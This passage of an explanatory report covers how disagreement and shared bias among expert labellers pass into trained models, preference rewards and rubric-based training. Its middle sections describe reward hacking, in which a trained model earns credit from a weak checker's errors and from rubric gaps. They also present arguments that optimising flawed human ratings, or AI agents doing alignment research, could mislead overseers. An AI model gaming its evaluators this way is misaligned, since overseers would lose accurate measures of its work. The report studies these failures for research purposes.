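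### Evidence since 2023

No direct replication on that scale seems to have appeared by late 2026, but a few newer studies test parts of the question. When one person supplies all the labels, the model learns what Gitau calls "that annotator's particular version of the standard". *Uncertainty-aware automatic TNM staging classification*, a 2024 study of lung-cancer scan reports, measured this effect by using reports from elsewhere to compare the model with the expert who had labelled all its training reports and with a second expert.

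| Label | Kappa with the expert who trained the model | Kappa with the other expert |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Lymph nodes | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Spread to other organs | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Uncertainty in the report | 0.56 | 0.46 |

On whether a report expressed uncertainty, the model's answers leaned most towards those of the expert who had labelled its training data. The two experts had also agreed less with each other on that question. On lymph nodes, it made almost no difference which expert had supplied the labels. An expert's personal habits probably matter most on tasks that rely more on judgment.

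Even on simple tasks, a model's predictions can depend on who labelled its training data. *JAX Animal Behavior System (JABS)* (2026) trained separate models on different people's labels of mice turning left or right in videos. All the models were accurate, but those trained on different people's labels still gave different predictions. In *Investigating annotator bias in comment quality and incivility classification by formal education* (2026), models that identified high-quality online comments performed differently depending on the education of the people who labelled their training data. Those annotators were crowdworkers, so the result is only weak evidence about professionals.

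Pooling labels from several experts can make a model more consistent than any of them, much as averaging did for Goldberg's psychologists. *Deep aerenchyma* (2026) trained a model on pooled expert outlines of air spaces in rice roots. An independent expert judged the model at least as consistent as individual annotators, and its errors were mostly slight shifts in a boundary. The model would also have learned any errors the experts shared.

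## How do expert preferences and rubrics carry these errors into language models?

The models in the last section learned to copy labels. Developers often train language models differently, by turning expert judgements into a reward and adjusting the model until its answers score well. While a model that copies labels repeats an error about as often as the experts made it, a model trained on a reward can make the error far more often, because training favours any answer that scores well, even when the score is wrong.

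### From comparisons to a reward

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), an expert reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. A reward model learns to give every answer a score, *r*, that predicts such choices. The Bradley–Terry formula links the scores to the choices:

P(expert prefers X to Y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(X) − r(Y)))

Two answers with equal scores should each be chosen half the time. An answer that scores 1 point higher than the other should be chosen 73 per cent of the time, and one that scores 2 points higher should be chosen 88 per cent of the time. During training, an algorithm raises the score of each chosen answer and lowers the score of the rejected one, making the largest changes when the rejected answer had the higher score.

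The developer then adjusts the language model to maximise

average reward − β × distance from the original model

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the probabilities of the model's answers have moved. The developer chooses β, and a smaller β allows the model to move further. The best solution multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's reward, and rescales the results to add up to 1. If β is 0.5, a 1-point advantage in reward multiplies an answer's odds against its rival by about seven. If β is 0.1, the factor is about 22,000. Some developers use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which has the same objective but doesn't need a separate reward model.

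Comparisons remove the level noise that arises when some experts mark every answer lower than others do by the same amount. The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so an expert who would mark every answer a point lower than colleagues makes the same choices as they do. Pattern noise remains. Comparisons also lose information, since an expert who thinks both answers are dangerous can record only which is less dangerous.

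*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) identifies three assumptions behind this procedure: each person has a preference, the task captures it, and pooling the choices of people who disagree recovers the true signal. Some choices may not reflect a preference. An expert who prefers neither of two drafts still has to pick one, and the reward model learns from that choice as it does from any other.

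### Pooling two opposite standards

Suppose expert A prefers answers with an explicit disclaimer and expert B prefers answers without one. Each follows their standard in 90 per cent of comparisons and makes a mistake in the rest. The developer pools their choices without recording who made them. The original model adds a disclaimer half the time, and the two answers in each pair differ only in whether they include one.

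| A's share of the comparisons | Choices favouring the disclaimer | Reward advantage of the disclaimer | Trained model adds it (β = 0.5) | Trained model adds it (β = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 58% | 0.32 | 66% | 96% |
| 70% | 66% | 0.66 | 79% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 82% | 1.52 | 95% | Almost 100% |

When two experts disagree about whether answers should include a disclaimer, the reward model learns a compromise that depends on how many comparisons each expert supplied. If they supplied equal numbers, it learns no preference, although both experts have a strong one. If expert A, who favours the disclaimer, supplied 60 per cent of the comparisons, perhaps only because A had more free hours that week, answers with the disclaimer get a slightly higher reward. When β, the weight of the penalty for departing from the original model, is small, training on that reward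 produces a model that adds the disclaimer almost every time.

With numerical scores, a reward model trained to minimise squared error learns the average. If expert A gives an answer 4, expert B gives it 2, and each supplies half the scores, the model learns 3. Jafari and colleagues call such pooled labels "arithmetic compromises". The answer with the highest average may be acceptable to both experts, but it may also be one that neither would have chosen.

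*Hidden Consensus* (2026) argues that methods designed for diverse preferences can also lose legitimate alternatives if they end by selecting a single target for the model.

### How much noise can preference training tolerate?

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) ran the standard early simulation in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*. They trained a large "gold" reward model and treated its scores as the truth. They corrupted its choices between pairs of answers, trained a smaller language model on the corrupted choices with DPO, and used the gold model to count how often the trained model's answers beat the original model's. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts and replying helpfully in dialogues.

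When no more than 30 per cent of choices were wrong, each increase of 10 percentage points in wrong choices lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40 per cent, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Even when 45 per cent of choices were wrong, the trained model beat the original more than half the time. The 30-point loss highlighted in the paper's abstract applies only where the labels are already close to random.

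The Bradley–Terry formula helps explain the shape of this curve. If everyone agrees that X is better than Y but a fraction *n* of the recorded choices are wrong, the reward model learns to score X higher than Y by ln((1 − n)/n). This gap is 1.39 points at 20 per cent noise, 0.41 at 40 per cent and 0.20 at 45 per cent. X keeps the higher score until half the choices are wrong, but the shrinking gap becomes hard to estimate from limited data.

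Gao and colleagues tried three kinds of noise: random flips, errors concentrated on close pairs, and errors from an imprecise reward model. At the same noise rate, all three did similar harm. None of them consistently favoured a feature such as length or confidence, so the experiment shows that training can tolerate undirected errors but doesn't test the effect of a bias that labellers share. The language model had 770 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, so the exact percentages are now mainly of historical interest.

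Newer work still commonly uses random flips to simulate annotation errors. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) swaps the chosen and rejected answers in a fixed share of pairs, and describes this as representing annotations that are "noisy, subjective, or contradictory". Random flips represent noise well, but they don't represent contradictions between experts who follow different rules, because those experts' choices depend on what the answers contain.

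*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lets annotators' error rate vary from case to case. When a reward model fits the labels for a case, each label, correct or wrong, contributes to training in proportion to how often annotators give it. So if annotators are usually wrong about a certain kind of answer, the reward model learns the wrong score for it, even when most labels in the dataset are right.

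They also estimated how many labels in five public preference datasets are noisy.

| Dataset | Annotators | Labels flagged as possibly noisy |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and models | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Models | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 47.8% |

These percentages are the share of labels flagged by Cleanlab, a program that looks for labels that conflict with a trained model's predictions. They should not be read as error rates. With two possible answers, a model that couldn't predict the labels at all would conflict with roughly half of them, so the figure for SHP may mean only that its labels are hard to predict. The program would also flag labels from a careful expert with an unusual standard. The paper's proposed training method, which leaves out labels that clash with those of similar cases, has the same problem.

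*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) suggests that larger models may cope better with noise, but cautions that size doesn't remove systematic conflicts between annotators. The disclaimer example leads to the same conclusion. A more capable reward model would estimate the pooled preference more accurately, but that preference would still depend on which annotators did more of the labelling.

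### Training on rubrics

Many professional questions have answers too long and varied for a single comparison to be informative. In rubric-based reinforcement learning, experts write a list of criteria for each prompt and give each criterion a weight. Another language model, the checker, decides which criteria an answer meets. The usual reward is

reward = sum of the weights of all criteria met / sum of the positive weights

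Suppose a user asks about chest pain. A doctor gives 5 points for advising emergency care, 3 for asking about other symptoms and 2 for plain language, and subtracts 4 for recommending a specific drug dose. An answer that advises emergency care in plain language but also recommends a dose scores (5 + 2 − 4) / 10 = 0.3. The model being trained writes several answers to the same prompt, and the algorithm makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

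Expert variance enters when a doctor writes the rubric. Suppose one doctor gives 5 points for advising emergency care, 3 for asking about symptoms and 2 for plain wording, while another swaps the first two values. A plainly worded answer that advises emergency care but asks nothing earns 0.7 of the points from the first doctor and 0.5 from the second. The scores reverse for a plainly worded answer that asks about symptoms but doesn't mention emergency care, so the two rubrics would train the model in opposite directions. A doctor may also leave out a criterion that a colleague thinks essential. If only one doctor writes the rubric for each prompt, no agreement statistic will show these differences.

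A rubric's wording adds variance because the checker has to interpret it. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had two models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, check reports by three AI research systems against 931 criteria written by experienced AI researchers. The checkers agreed on 78.5 per cent of verdicts, with a kappa of 0.53. They disagreed on 27.9 per cent of criteria that called for critical analysis, compared with 14 to 15 per cent of criteria about listing items or about depth. OpenAI's system scored 0.62 with one checker and 0.77 with the other. Both checkers ranked the three systems in the same order, but the gap between the top two was statistically significant with only one checker.

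A checker that is equally lenient with every answer does little harm in training, because the algorithm compares answers to the same prompt with one another. Inconsistent verdicts do more harm. If ten answers are equally good on some criterion and the checker passes each with probability one-half, about five earn credit by luck, and training reinforces whatever else those five have in common.

### Dropping unstable criteria

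Yin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RAR²*, published in November, tried to remove this kind of noise. During training, their checker judges each of 16 answers five times on every criterion. The variance of its verdicts then splits into two parts:

variance of verdicts = stable differences between answers + inconsistency on the same answer

The intraclass correlation makes the same split, but with labels from several experts instead of repeated verdicts from one checker. The researchers use the Spearman–Brown formula to calculate the reliability of the average of the five verdicts. They keep a criterion if it is likely enough that stable differences account for at least half the variance of that average. This standard is fairly lenient, since the average of five verdicts reaches a reliability of one-half when a single verdict has a reliability of only one-sixth. They also keep criteria when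 there is too little evidence to decide, or when a developer has marked them as too important to drop.

More than 40 per cent of the training signal on HealthBench came from unstable criteria. The table compares plain rubric training with RAR² for the larger of the two trained models, which has 30 billion parameters.

| Test | Plain rubric training | RAR² |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 69.7% | 74.3% |
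| Finance and law, standard tasks | 47.5% | 52.2% |
| Finance and law, hard tasks | 38.7% | 41.7% |
| Five professional fields, global tasks | 31.0% | 33.8% |
| Five professional fields, Chinese tasks | 32.3% | 35.5% |

The plain method also averaged repeated verdicts, so the gain comes from dropping criteria, not just from asking the checker more often. The advantage over the best competing method was smaller, averaging 1.9 points. The finance and law results are useful because so much other evidence comes from medicine. But the test scores also depend on a model's verdicts, so a consistent mistake by the checker could raise them too.

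A checker can be consistent and still be wrong. Yin and colleagues removed the random variation between runs by having the checker always choose its most likely output, but its agreement with human experts was then more than 15 per cent lower than in a setting that let it reason at length. Their reliability test would not detect a checker that misreads a criterion the same way every time, and an important criterion that is hard to apply might fail it.

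Three human experts separately checked the training signal that RAR² kept, using 100 samples from each of two benchmarks, and agreed with it more than 95 per cent of the time. This is encouraging, but much higher than the rate at which HealthBench's physicians agreed with one another, so the experts were probably judging clearer cases or answering a narrower question. RAR² also measures only the checker's inconsistency, so it can't detect whether another doctor would have written a different list.

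### Gaming the checker and the rubric

Reward hacking means raising the reward without the improvement it was supposed to measure. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, May 2026) separates hacking that exploits the checker's mistakes from hacking that exploits gaps in the rubric.

Researchers trained a model with 7 billion parameters on medical and scientific questions, using either a weak checker (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). Three more capable models acted as a reference panel. Before training, the weak checker agreed with the panel on 83 per cent of medical criteria and 76 per cent of scientific ones. At regular intervals, the researchers calculated the share, by weight, of newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected.

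| | Weak checker, start of training | Weak checker, end of training | Strong checker, throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | 39% | 65% | 15–21% |
| Scientific questions | 63% | 75% | 19–28% |

With the weak checker, the training reward kept rising while the panel's scores levelled off. On HealthBench, an outside test, the medical model's score peaked partway through training and then lost a quarter of its gain. With the strong checker, the model was still improving at the end of training, and the share of wrong credits showed no upward trend.

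In 36 per cent of the mistakes, the checker gave full credit to an answer that met only part of a criterion, such as one of two required facts. In another 35 per cent, it credited something that the answer implied but never stated. In the rest, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic. The weak checker made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. Using a stronger checker may therefore reduce the number of errors without changing their direction.

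A more accurate checker didn't solve the problem of incomplete rubrics. In the medical run with the strong checker, three judges using the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 per cent of prompts. Without the rubric, the same judges preferred the original model's answers on 78.4 per cent. On 7-point scales, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

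Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that this happened because rubrics mostly reward what an answer contains. In their automatically generated training rubrics, such criteria carried 90 per cent of the weight, while criteria that penalised errors or unwanted content carried 9 per cent. The rubrics that physicians wrote for HealthBench also put most of their weight, 76 per cent, on what an answer contains. Listing the facts a good answer should include is easier than listing all the ways an answer can mislead. If most experts write rubrics like this, the tendency is a shared bias.

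The evidence for that explanation is correlational. The researchers didn't train a model on rubrics with more penalties to test whether that preserved quality, and they ran each configuration only once. The reference judges are also models, and they agreed with human graders only about as well as human graders agree with one another. A bias toward long answers, common in such judges, can't explain this result because they preferred the shorter answers without the rubric.

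### Are systematic errors worse than random ones?

Researchers in AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems pursue what people intend, have long worried about errors that training can exploit. Eliezer Yudkowsky gave a well-known version of the argument in *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 essay on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He writes that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". The best prediction of their ratings therefore includes the errors, and a system that maximises the predicted ratings will seek out the cases that raters overrate. Yudkowsky concludes that a powerful AI that perfectly maximised the rewards people assign would kill them.

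The direction of rating errors matters because averaging doesn't remove errors that raters share. Suppose the ideal answer to a question is 200 words long, and quality falls with the square of the distance from that length, by 1 point at 100 or 300 words and by 4 points at 400. If raters make large but random errors, their average rating still peaks at 200 words, given enough ratings. If every rater adds 1 point per 100 words because long answers look thorough, the average peaks at 250 words, where the answer is 0.25 points worse than the ideal. If they add 4 points per 100 words, the average peaks at 400 words and the loss is 4 points.

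The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists preferences for longer answers and for fluent but wrong ones among the common faults in preference data. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn that evaluators' biases can cause systematic errors even under methods designed to help people supervise more capable models.

As the example also shows, a modest bias does modest harm as long as raters still notice when quality falls sharply. Yudkowsky's stronger conclusion, that the result is catastrophic, requires that raters score some disastrous answers highly and that training is powerful enough to find those answers. People who disagree about the argument mostly disagree about these two conditions.

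Neural networks can learn well from data in which the right label is only slightly more common than the wrong ones. The 2024 simulations are consistent with this, since training still helped when 45 per cent of choices were wrong, but those errors had no consistent direction. Biased ratings can do more harm, because if raters are wrong about most answers of a certain kind, the right label is no longer the more common one for those answers.

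Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed RLHF, answered Yudkowsky's essay as a whole in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agrees that developers must get alignment right on the first critical attempt, but argues that they can learn from experiments and failures before then. The rubric study partly supports him, because researchers produced reward hacking in a small model, measured it and sorted it into recurring types. But such experiments need a better judge than the one used in training, and there may not be one for the most capable systems.

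The UK's AI Security Institute has looked for methods that would work despite systematic errors. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025) explains that repeating a question can deal with random noise in people's answers, but avoiding a systematic error requires asking different questions. It considers a debate in which one AI system defends a claim and another attacks it, while people answer the small questions that decide the dispute. Because the attacker may overrule people's answers to a small fraction of questions, the defender can win only with an argument that doesn't depend on any small set of answers being right.

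The post acknowledges a serious gap, since people may be wrong about only 1 per cent of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters might steer the argument towards those questions. This is Yudkowsky's concern in another form. It is also hard to check that the error rate is as low as 1 per cent when nobody knows the right answers.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), at the same institute, argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that the problem could affect safety research itself. They say alignment research includes many tasks without clear criteria, on which human judgement is systematically flawed. AI agents doing this research could produce convincing but badly misleading safety assessments, even without trying to deceive anyone.

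The experiments support the weaker claim, that training can find systematic errors and make them more common. Wrong credits rose as training with the weak checker went on, while the reported harm from random noise was small until nearly half the labels were wrong. The experiments don't establish the stronger claim. In the rubric study, judges working without the rubric found that training with the weak checker had lowered overall quality by 2.26 points on the 7-point scale for medical questions and 1.65 for scientific ones. With the strong checker, the losses were 0.95 and 0.31. These were small models under moderate training, so the results provide little evidence about a system capable enough to find the disastrous answers Yudkowsky has in mind. Most of the errors tested were also made by models. It would be more informative to compare random and systematic errors made by human experts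 at the same rate, but no such experiment seems to have been published.

### Models in place of experts

Experts are expensive, so developers often use language models to supply the labels as well as to check the criteria. In the older studies that Gao and colleagues collected, models' choices differed from the reference answers in 15 to 41 per cent of cases, depending on the task, compared with 19 to 37 per cent for crowdworkers.

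Models also disagree with one another. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, May 2026), five models labelled answers about drugs, weapons and banned substances as safe or unsafe. Each pair of models disagreed on between 10 and 20 per cent of the answers. Even models from the same family disagreed. Switching models could therefore change thousands of labels in a large dataset, even if the instructions stayed the same.

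The five models (two versions of GPT-4o and three small Qwen models) may have disagreed partly because the dataset came without detailed guidelines on what counts as unsafe. They are also much weaker than the models available in late 2026, and newer ones may agree more closely. Oesterling and colleagues infer that human annotators would disagree on even more labels, since earlier studies found that people disagree more than models do on safety tasks.

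Models trained on similar text may agree more closely because they make the same mistakes, as the two checkers in the rubric study did. Replacing a panel of experts with a panel of models may therefore reduce the variance in the labels but increase the shared bias.

Some developers also have a model, rather than an expert, write the rubric. In *RUBAS*, Loye, Su and colleagues (2026) trained AI agents to use software tools safely, with GPT-5.1 writing the criteria for each of 2,353 tasks. Program code checked every criterion except whether the agent had refused a request, which a model judged. Code gives the same result every time and suits criteria such as whether the agent called a required tool. One model's average risk score on four safety tests fell from 52.7 to 15.9 per cent. But code can't check whether the criteria were the right ones. Several experts writing rubrics would probably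 omit different things, whereas a danger that GPT-5.1 tends to omit could be missing from all 2,353 rubrics.

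## Why do these errors go unnoticed in training pipelines?

Developers can notice disagreement between experts only if the data still record it. A label passes through several steps after an expert assigns it and before the model is finished, and each step can remove evidence that another expert would have answered differently. The final test often doesn't reveal the problem because its labels went through the same steps.

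### What a label loses on the way

In the simplest pipeline, one radiologist marks a scan as showing a tumour and nobody else looks at it, so the data contains no disagreement. *"Garbage In, Garbage Out" Revisited* (Geiger, Cope and colleagues, 2021) found that many medical papers took their labels from diagnoses in patients' records, which usually give only the doctor's conclusion.

If three radiologists read every scan, the developer may store only the majority's answer. Suppose each radiologist is right 80 per cent of the time, on ill and healthy patients alike, and errs independently of the others. They will be unanimous on 52 per cent of scans, and those labels will be right about 98 per cent of the time. On the other 48 per cent they will split two to one, and the majority will be right only 80 per cent of the time. The two kinds of label look the same in the stored data. Gitau makes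 this point about bone-marrow cells, where a majority vote gives a borderline cell a definite label.

The developer may then delete the annotators' identities, perhaps for privacy, and merge the file with data from other hospitals. The table shows what nobody can work out after these changes.

| What the file still holds | What nobody can work out from it |
|---|---|
| Every label and who gave it, but no repeat readings | How much of the disagreement is occasion noise |
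| Every label, without identities | Which experts are stricter or less accurate |
| One majority label per case | Which cases divided the panel |
| One label per case, merged with other hospitals' data | Which hospital's standard a label follows |

Other developers then reuse the file. Geiger and colleagues examined a sample that included 103 papers using human labels, and 58 of these relied entirely on existing labels. Not describing the labelling is somewhat excusable when a paper reuses data, since readers can look up the original source, but only if that source describes it. In 39 of the 103 papers, the auditors had to infer that people had made the labels because the text did not make this explicit.

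Labels for self-driving cars also pass between companies, since one firm may annotate the sensor data, another train the model and a carmaker install the result. For *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development*, Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 specialists from six companies and four research institutes in Europe. The interviewees described poor logging, mismatched hand-offs and no systematic way to send errors back to the annotators. One said that teams couldn't adjust their approach during annotation, "and mistakes get repeated". The researchers dropped any problem that came up three times or fewer, so their list of 18 error types reflects what practitioners remember rather than how often each error occurs.

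### Testing a model on its own panel's labels

Developers usually set aside part of a labelled dataset for testing and train on the rest. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools* explains that they therefore use the same set of labels to train the model and to measure its accuracy. Any bias the expert panel shares appears in both parts, which makes the test circular.

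Suppose a test set contains 1,000 scans, and 60 of them show an early form of a disease that everyone on the panel has learned to ignore. The panel labels the other 940 correctly. Model A has learned the panel's error and labels all 60 early cases healthy, while model B labels all 60 as diseased. Each model also makes 30 mistakes on the other 940 scans.

| Source of the test labels | Model A | Model B | A model that is always right |
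|---|---|---|---|
| The panel that labelled the training data | 97% | 91% | 94% |
| A new panel that recognises half the early cases | 94% | 94% | 97% |
| Follow-up that reveals every case | 91% | 97% | 100% |

On the original panel's labels, model A scores higher than both model B and a model that never makes a mistake. A developer who tries many versions and keeps the highest scorer will therefore tend to choose the one that best reproduces the panel's error. A larger test set would make the scores more precise without changing their order. Scans from another hospital wouldn't help either if the same panel labelled them. Even on labels from a new panel that shared only half of the bias, A and B would score the same, which is why checks against patients' outcomes are valuable.

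Random mistakes in the test labels do less harm. If they are equally likely on every scan, they narrow the measured gap between two models but leave the better one ahead.

A shared bias reverses the ranking only if it affects enough cases to outweigh the models' other differences. With 5 early cases instead of 60, model A's advantage would be half a percentage point, and model B could overcome it by making six fewer mistakes elsewhere. But competing models may differ by only a point or two, so even a small bias could determine which one a developer releases.

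Circular testing also distorts comparisons between models and doctors. An outside radiologist who recognises the early disease could score at most 94 per cent on the panel's labels. The developer could then truthfully report that model A, at 97 per cent, had outperformed an expert.

Casper, Davies and colleagues explain in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) that developers usually test a reward model indirectly, by training a language model with it and evaluating the answers. Training and evaluation both rely on human approval, so they tend to fail in the same cases. If annotators prefer confident answers, for example, the reward model will learn to reward confidence, and evaluators with the same preference will approve of the result.

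### How much do published papers disclose?

Readers could allow for some of these problems if papers described their labelling, but many don't. *Garbage In, Garbage Out?* (2019), a first audit led by Geiger, examined papers that trained models on Twitter data. Among those with new human labels, about 75 per cent gave some information about who the labellers were and 55 per cent reported how many there were.

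The follow-up by Geiger and colleagues sampled 200 papers published between 2013 and 2018 from across the sciences and humanities. Only 45 of them had collected new human labels.

| What the paper reported | Papers (of 45) |
|---|---|
| Who the labellers were | 26 |
| Any details of their training | 7 |
| That several people labelled every item | 6 |
| A measure of agreement | 3 |

Agreement between labellers was available for 7 per cent of the new datasets. Eight other papers stated that each item had a single labeller, and 31 gave no information either way. The auditors think it reasonable to assume that most of those 31 also used one labeller per item. If so, the main problem was that researchers never collected second opinions rather than that they hid them.

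A much larger audit, *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), used an AI model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 language technology papers published between 2018 and 2025. The papers stated the annotators' expertise for 86.5 per cent of tasks but described their training for only 18.7 per cent, and they released the guidelines for 34.1 per cent. They often left out agreement figures and how annotators settled disagreements. Papers that used people to evaluate a model disclosed less than papers that built a dataset, although the evaluations often supported the papers' main claims.

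Asking authors for more information may not be enough. In 2022, conferences run by the Association for Computational Linguistics introduced a checklist with questions about annotation. Reporting had been improving since 2018, but Kunilovskaya and colleagues found that it improved more slowly after the checklist was introduced. They can't tell whether the checklist had any effect, since awareness of the issue was already growing.

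Both audits measure what authors wrote rather than what they did, and a team may have trained its annotators carefully without mentioning it. The 2026 figures may also be too optimistic because the researchers searched for papers that featured annotation in their titles or abstracts.

Audits also rely on human labels, and the people who produce those labels sometimes disagree. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) examines how 284 papers used people to evaluate long AI-written texts. Its coders agreed with the lead researchers on 81 per cent of yes-or-no questions, with a kappa of 0.51. The AI model in the larger audit matched the researchers' settled answers about 80 per cent of the time, roughly as often as two human coders agreed with each other. Errors of this size could shift individual percentages, but they are unlikely to explain why so few papers describe annotators' training.

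There is less evidence about the preference data used to train language models. Jafari and colleagues cite Casper and colleagues for the claim that a review of major papers found agreement statistics missing from most methodology sections. But Casper and colleagues broadly surveyed the problems with this kind of training and did not audit what papers report. They do mention that three prominent papers reported agreement rates between 63 and 77 per cent. Those rates correspond to kappas of about 0.26 and 0.54 if annotators choose between two answers and pick each equally often. Most papers may well omit agreement statistics, but the claim needs better support.

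*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) compares how developers choose annotators, instruct them and combine their judgements. Their methods differ widely, and their technical reports often give only partial reasons for them or none. A reader may not be able to tell whether a company averaged its annotators' conflicting judgements because it considered the differences noise or because averaging was convenient.

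### Why organisations don't look

People who buy AI tools often have little to go on besides an accuracy score and the labellers' qualifications. *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf, 2021) describes an 11-month field study, conducted in 2019, of how a large US hospital evaluated five AI tools for reading medical images. The 23 managers in the study, all radiologists, looked first at each tool's AUC and then at who had supplied the labels. One manager said she would trust a tool for estimating children's bone age more if paediatric radiologists, rather than college students, had labelled its data.

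The published results satisfied the managers, so they tried the tools on the hospital's images, with labels from its own experts. All five tools fell short of expectations. The managers only then began to examine how uncertain the experts' labels were, and whether the developers had taught the models a different standard from the hospital's.

These trials don't show that bad training labels caused the failures. The hospital's patients and scanners may have differed from the developers', and its test labels were also expert opinions. For brain tumours, they came from one senior neuroradiologist. Still, the brain-tumour tool was clearly wrong when it marked half the scalp as tumour. The study is better evidence of how people buy AI. Even managers who were specialists in the field looked at the score first and questioned the labels only when a tool disappointed them.

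Developers also have incentives to neglect labels. *"Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work"* (Sambasivan et al., 2021) reports interviews with 53 AI practitioners in India, Africa and the United States, 92 per cent of whom had experienced at least one "data cascade", in which an early problem with the data causes trouble later in a project. The researchers partly blame incentives that reward people more for building models than for looking after data. Interviews can't establish how much damage the cascades did, but they help explain why a team might spend far more time on a model than on its labels.

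Even teams that care about labels can miss errors. *Iterative Quality Control Strategies for Expert Medical Image Labeling* (Freeman, Hammel and colleagues, 2021) reports interviews with 12 people from four medical-imaging teams at Google Health, where the researchers also worked. All four teams had trouble with differences between experts. In one pathology project, half the experts interpreted a question one way and half the other, which a manager said made at least half of the dataset useless. The team discovered the split only when it examined the data after the experts had finished. If it had stored only one label per case, without the expert's name, the two interpretations would have looked like random noise.

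Only one of the four teams monitored labels automatically once large-scale labelling had begun. The other three relied on spot checks. Google Health had clinical specialists and its own labelling software, so smaller developers probably check less.

Freeman and colleagues also describe how the labelling job itself could bias a whole panel. Developers often add extra examples of a rare disease so that the model trains on enough of them. An expert who notices far more disease than is usual in a clinic may start to doubt their own judgement and diagnose it less often. If most of the panel reacts like this, the dataset will contain too few positive labels.

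### Does repeated labelling cost too much?

Developers have a reasonable defence because specialists are scarce and expensive. Casper and colleagues consider the trade-off between cost and quality inherent in collecting human feedback. Kunilovskaya and colleagues faced it in their own audit, where at least two people examined each of 72 annotation tasks and then settled their differences to create a reliable reference standard. This cost about €6,300 in staff time, or €88 per task, while the AI model extracted the other 2,667 for €8,300, or about €3 per task. With a fixed budget, a developer may also get a better model from 10,000 cases labelled once than from 5,000 labelled twice.

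This is a good argument for using one label on most training cases, but it doesn't justify not knowing how much the experts disagree. Having a second expert label 300 randomly chosen cases out of 10,000 adds 3 per cent to the labelling bill. If the two experts agreed on 80 per cent of those cases, the developer would know their overall agreement rate to within about 4.5 percentage points. The audit similarly used a small, expensive set of human labels to check a large, cheap set.

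A developer who has already paid for several opinions can't cite cost as a reason to keep only the majority, because storing the other votes costs almost nothing. High prices also make early checks more valuable. Freeman and colleagues point out that collecting a large set of expert labels and training a model before assessing their quality is particularly risky, because the labels would be so expensive to replace.

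### Contractors who used AI to do the work

A buyer may not know whether a person made the judgement. Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that suppliers had dismissed several contractors for using AI when they were supposed to be improving OpenAI's models with their own judgement. One contractor said that people lost their jobs for this "all the time". Another admitted using AI and shared what they presented as a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work.

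Two of the contractors worked for Mercor. The company told Cox that its contracts prohibit using language models to complete projects, that it invests heavily in detecting misuse, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used them.

Detecting AI-generated work depends largely on other contractors, who review it. According to an internal document, these reviewers may not use AI-detection software, which it describes as unreliable. They look instead for signs such as repetitive wording, typical AI punctuation and suspiciously fast work. These signs help more with written feedback than with a choice between two answers, because the choice includes no writing by the contractor.

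Another contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox they either chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one. Random choices add noise, but deliberately wrong ones do more harm per label because each cancels out a correct choice.

Labels copied from a chatbot may be harder to notice than either. Contractors who consult the same chatbot tend to give the same answers, so a supplier that judges quality by agreement may rate their work highly. If the chatbot is an earlier version of the model in training, the developer is paying for its own model's answers, including the mistakes, while believing they are independent human judgements.

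Cox's sources are anonymous, and the article doesn't say how many labels were affected, so the problem could be minor or serious. The dismissals show that suppliers catch some offenders, but dismissing a contractor doesn't remove the labels already delivered. The case also exposes a weakness in how the hospital managers judged their tools, because credentials describe the person a supplier hired, who may not have labelled the data. Warwick Business School's *An image of AI* concludes that, for now, buyers are responsible for checking AI tools, but they can't check a label's origin if the supplier doesn't know it.

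### What the law requires

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to follow suitable practices for managing their training, validation and test data, including annotation and labelling. Providers must examine the data for biases that could affect people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The data must also be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors. An annex to the Act requires technical documentation to describe labelling procedures where relevant.

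Article 10 doesn't require a second expert or set a minimum level of agreement. Gitau argues that the Act implicitly requires agreement statistics, but notes that it doesn't define quality for inherently ambiguous labels. The standard "free of errors" is clear when a case has one right answer, but it gives little guidance to a developer whose psychiatrists disagree about what a good answer is.

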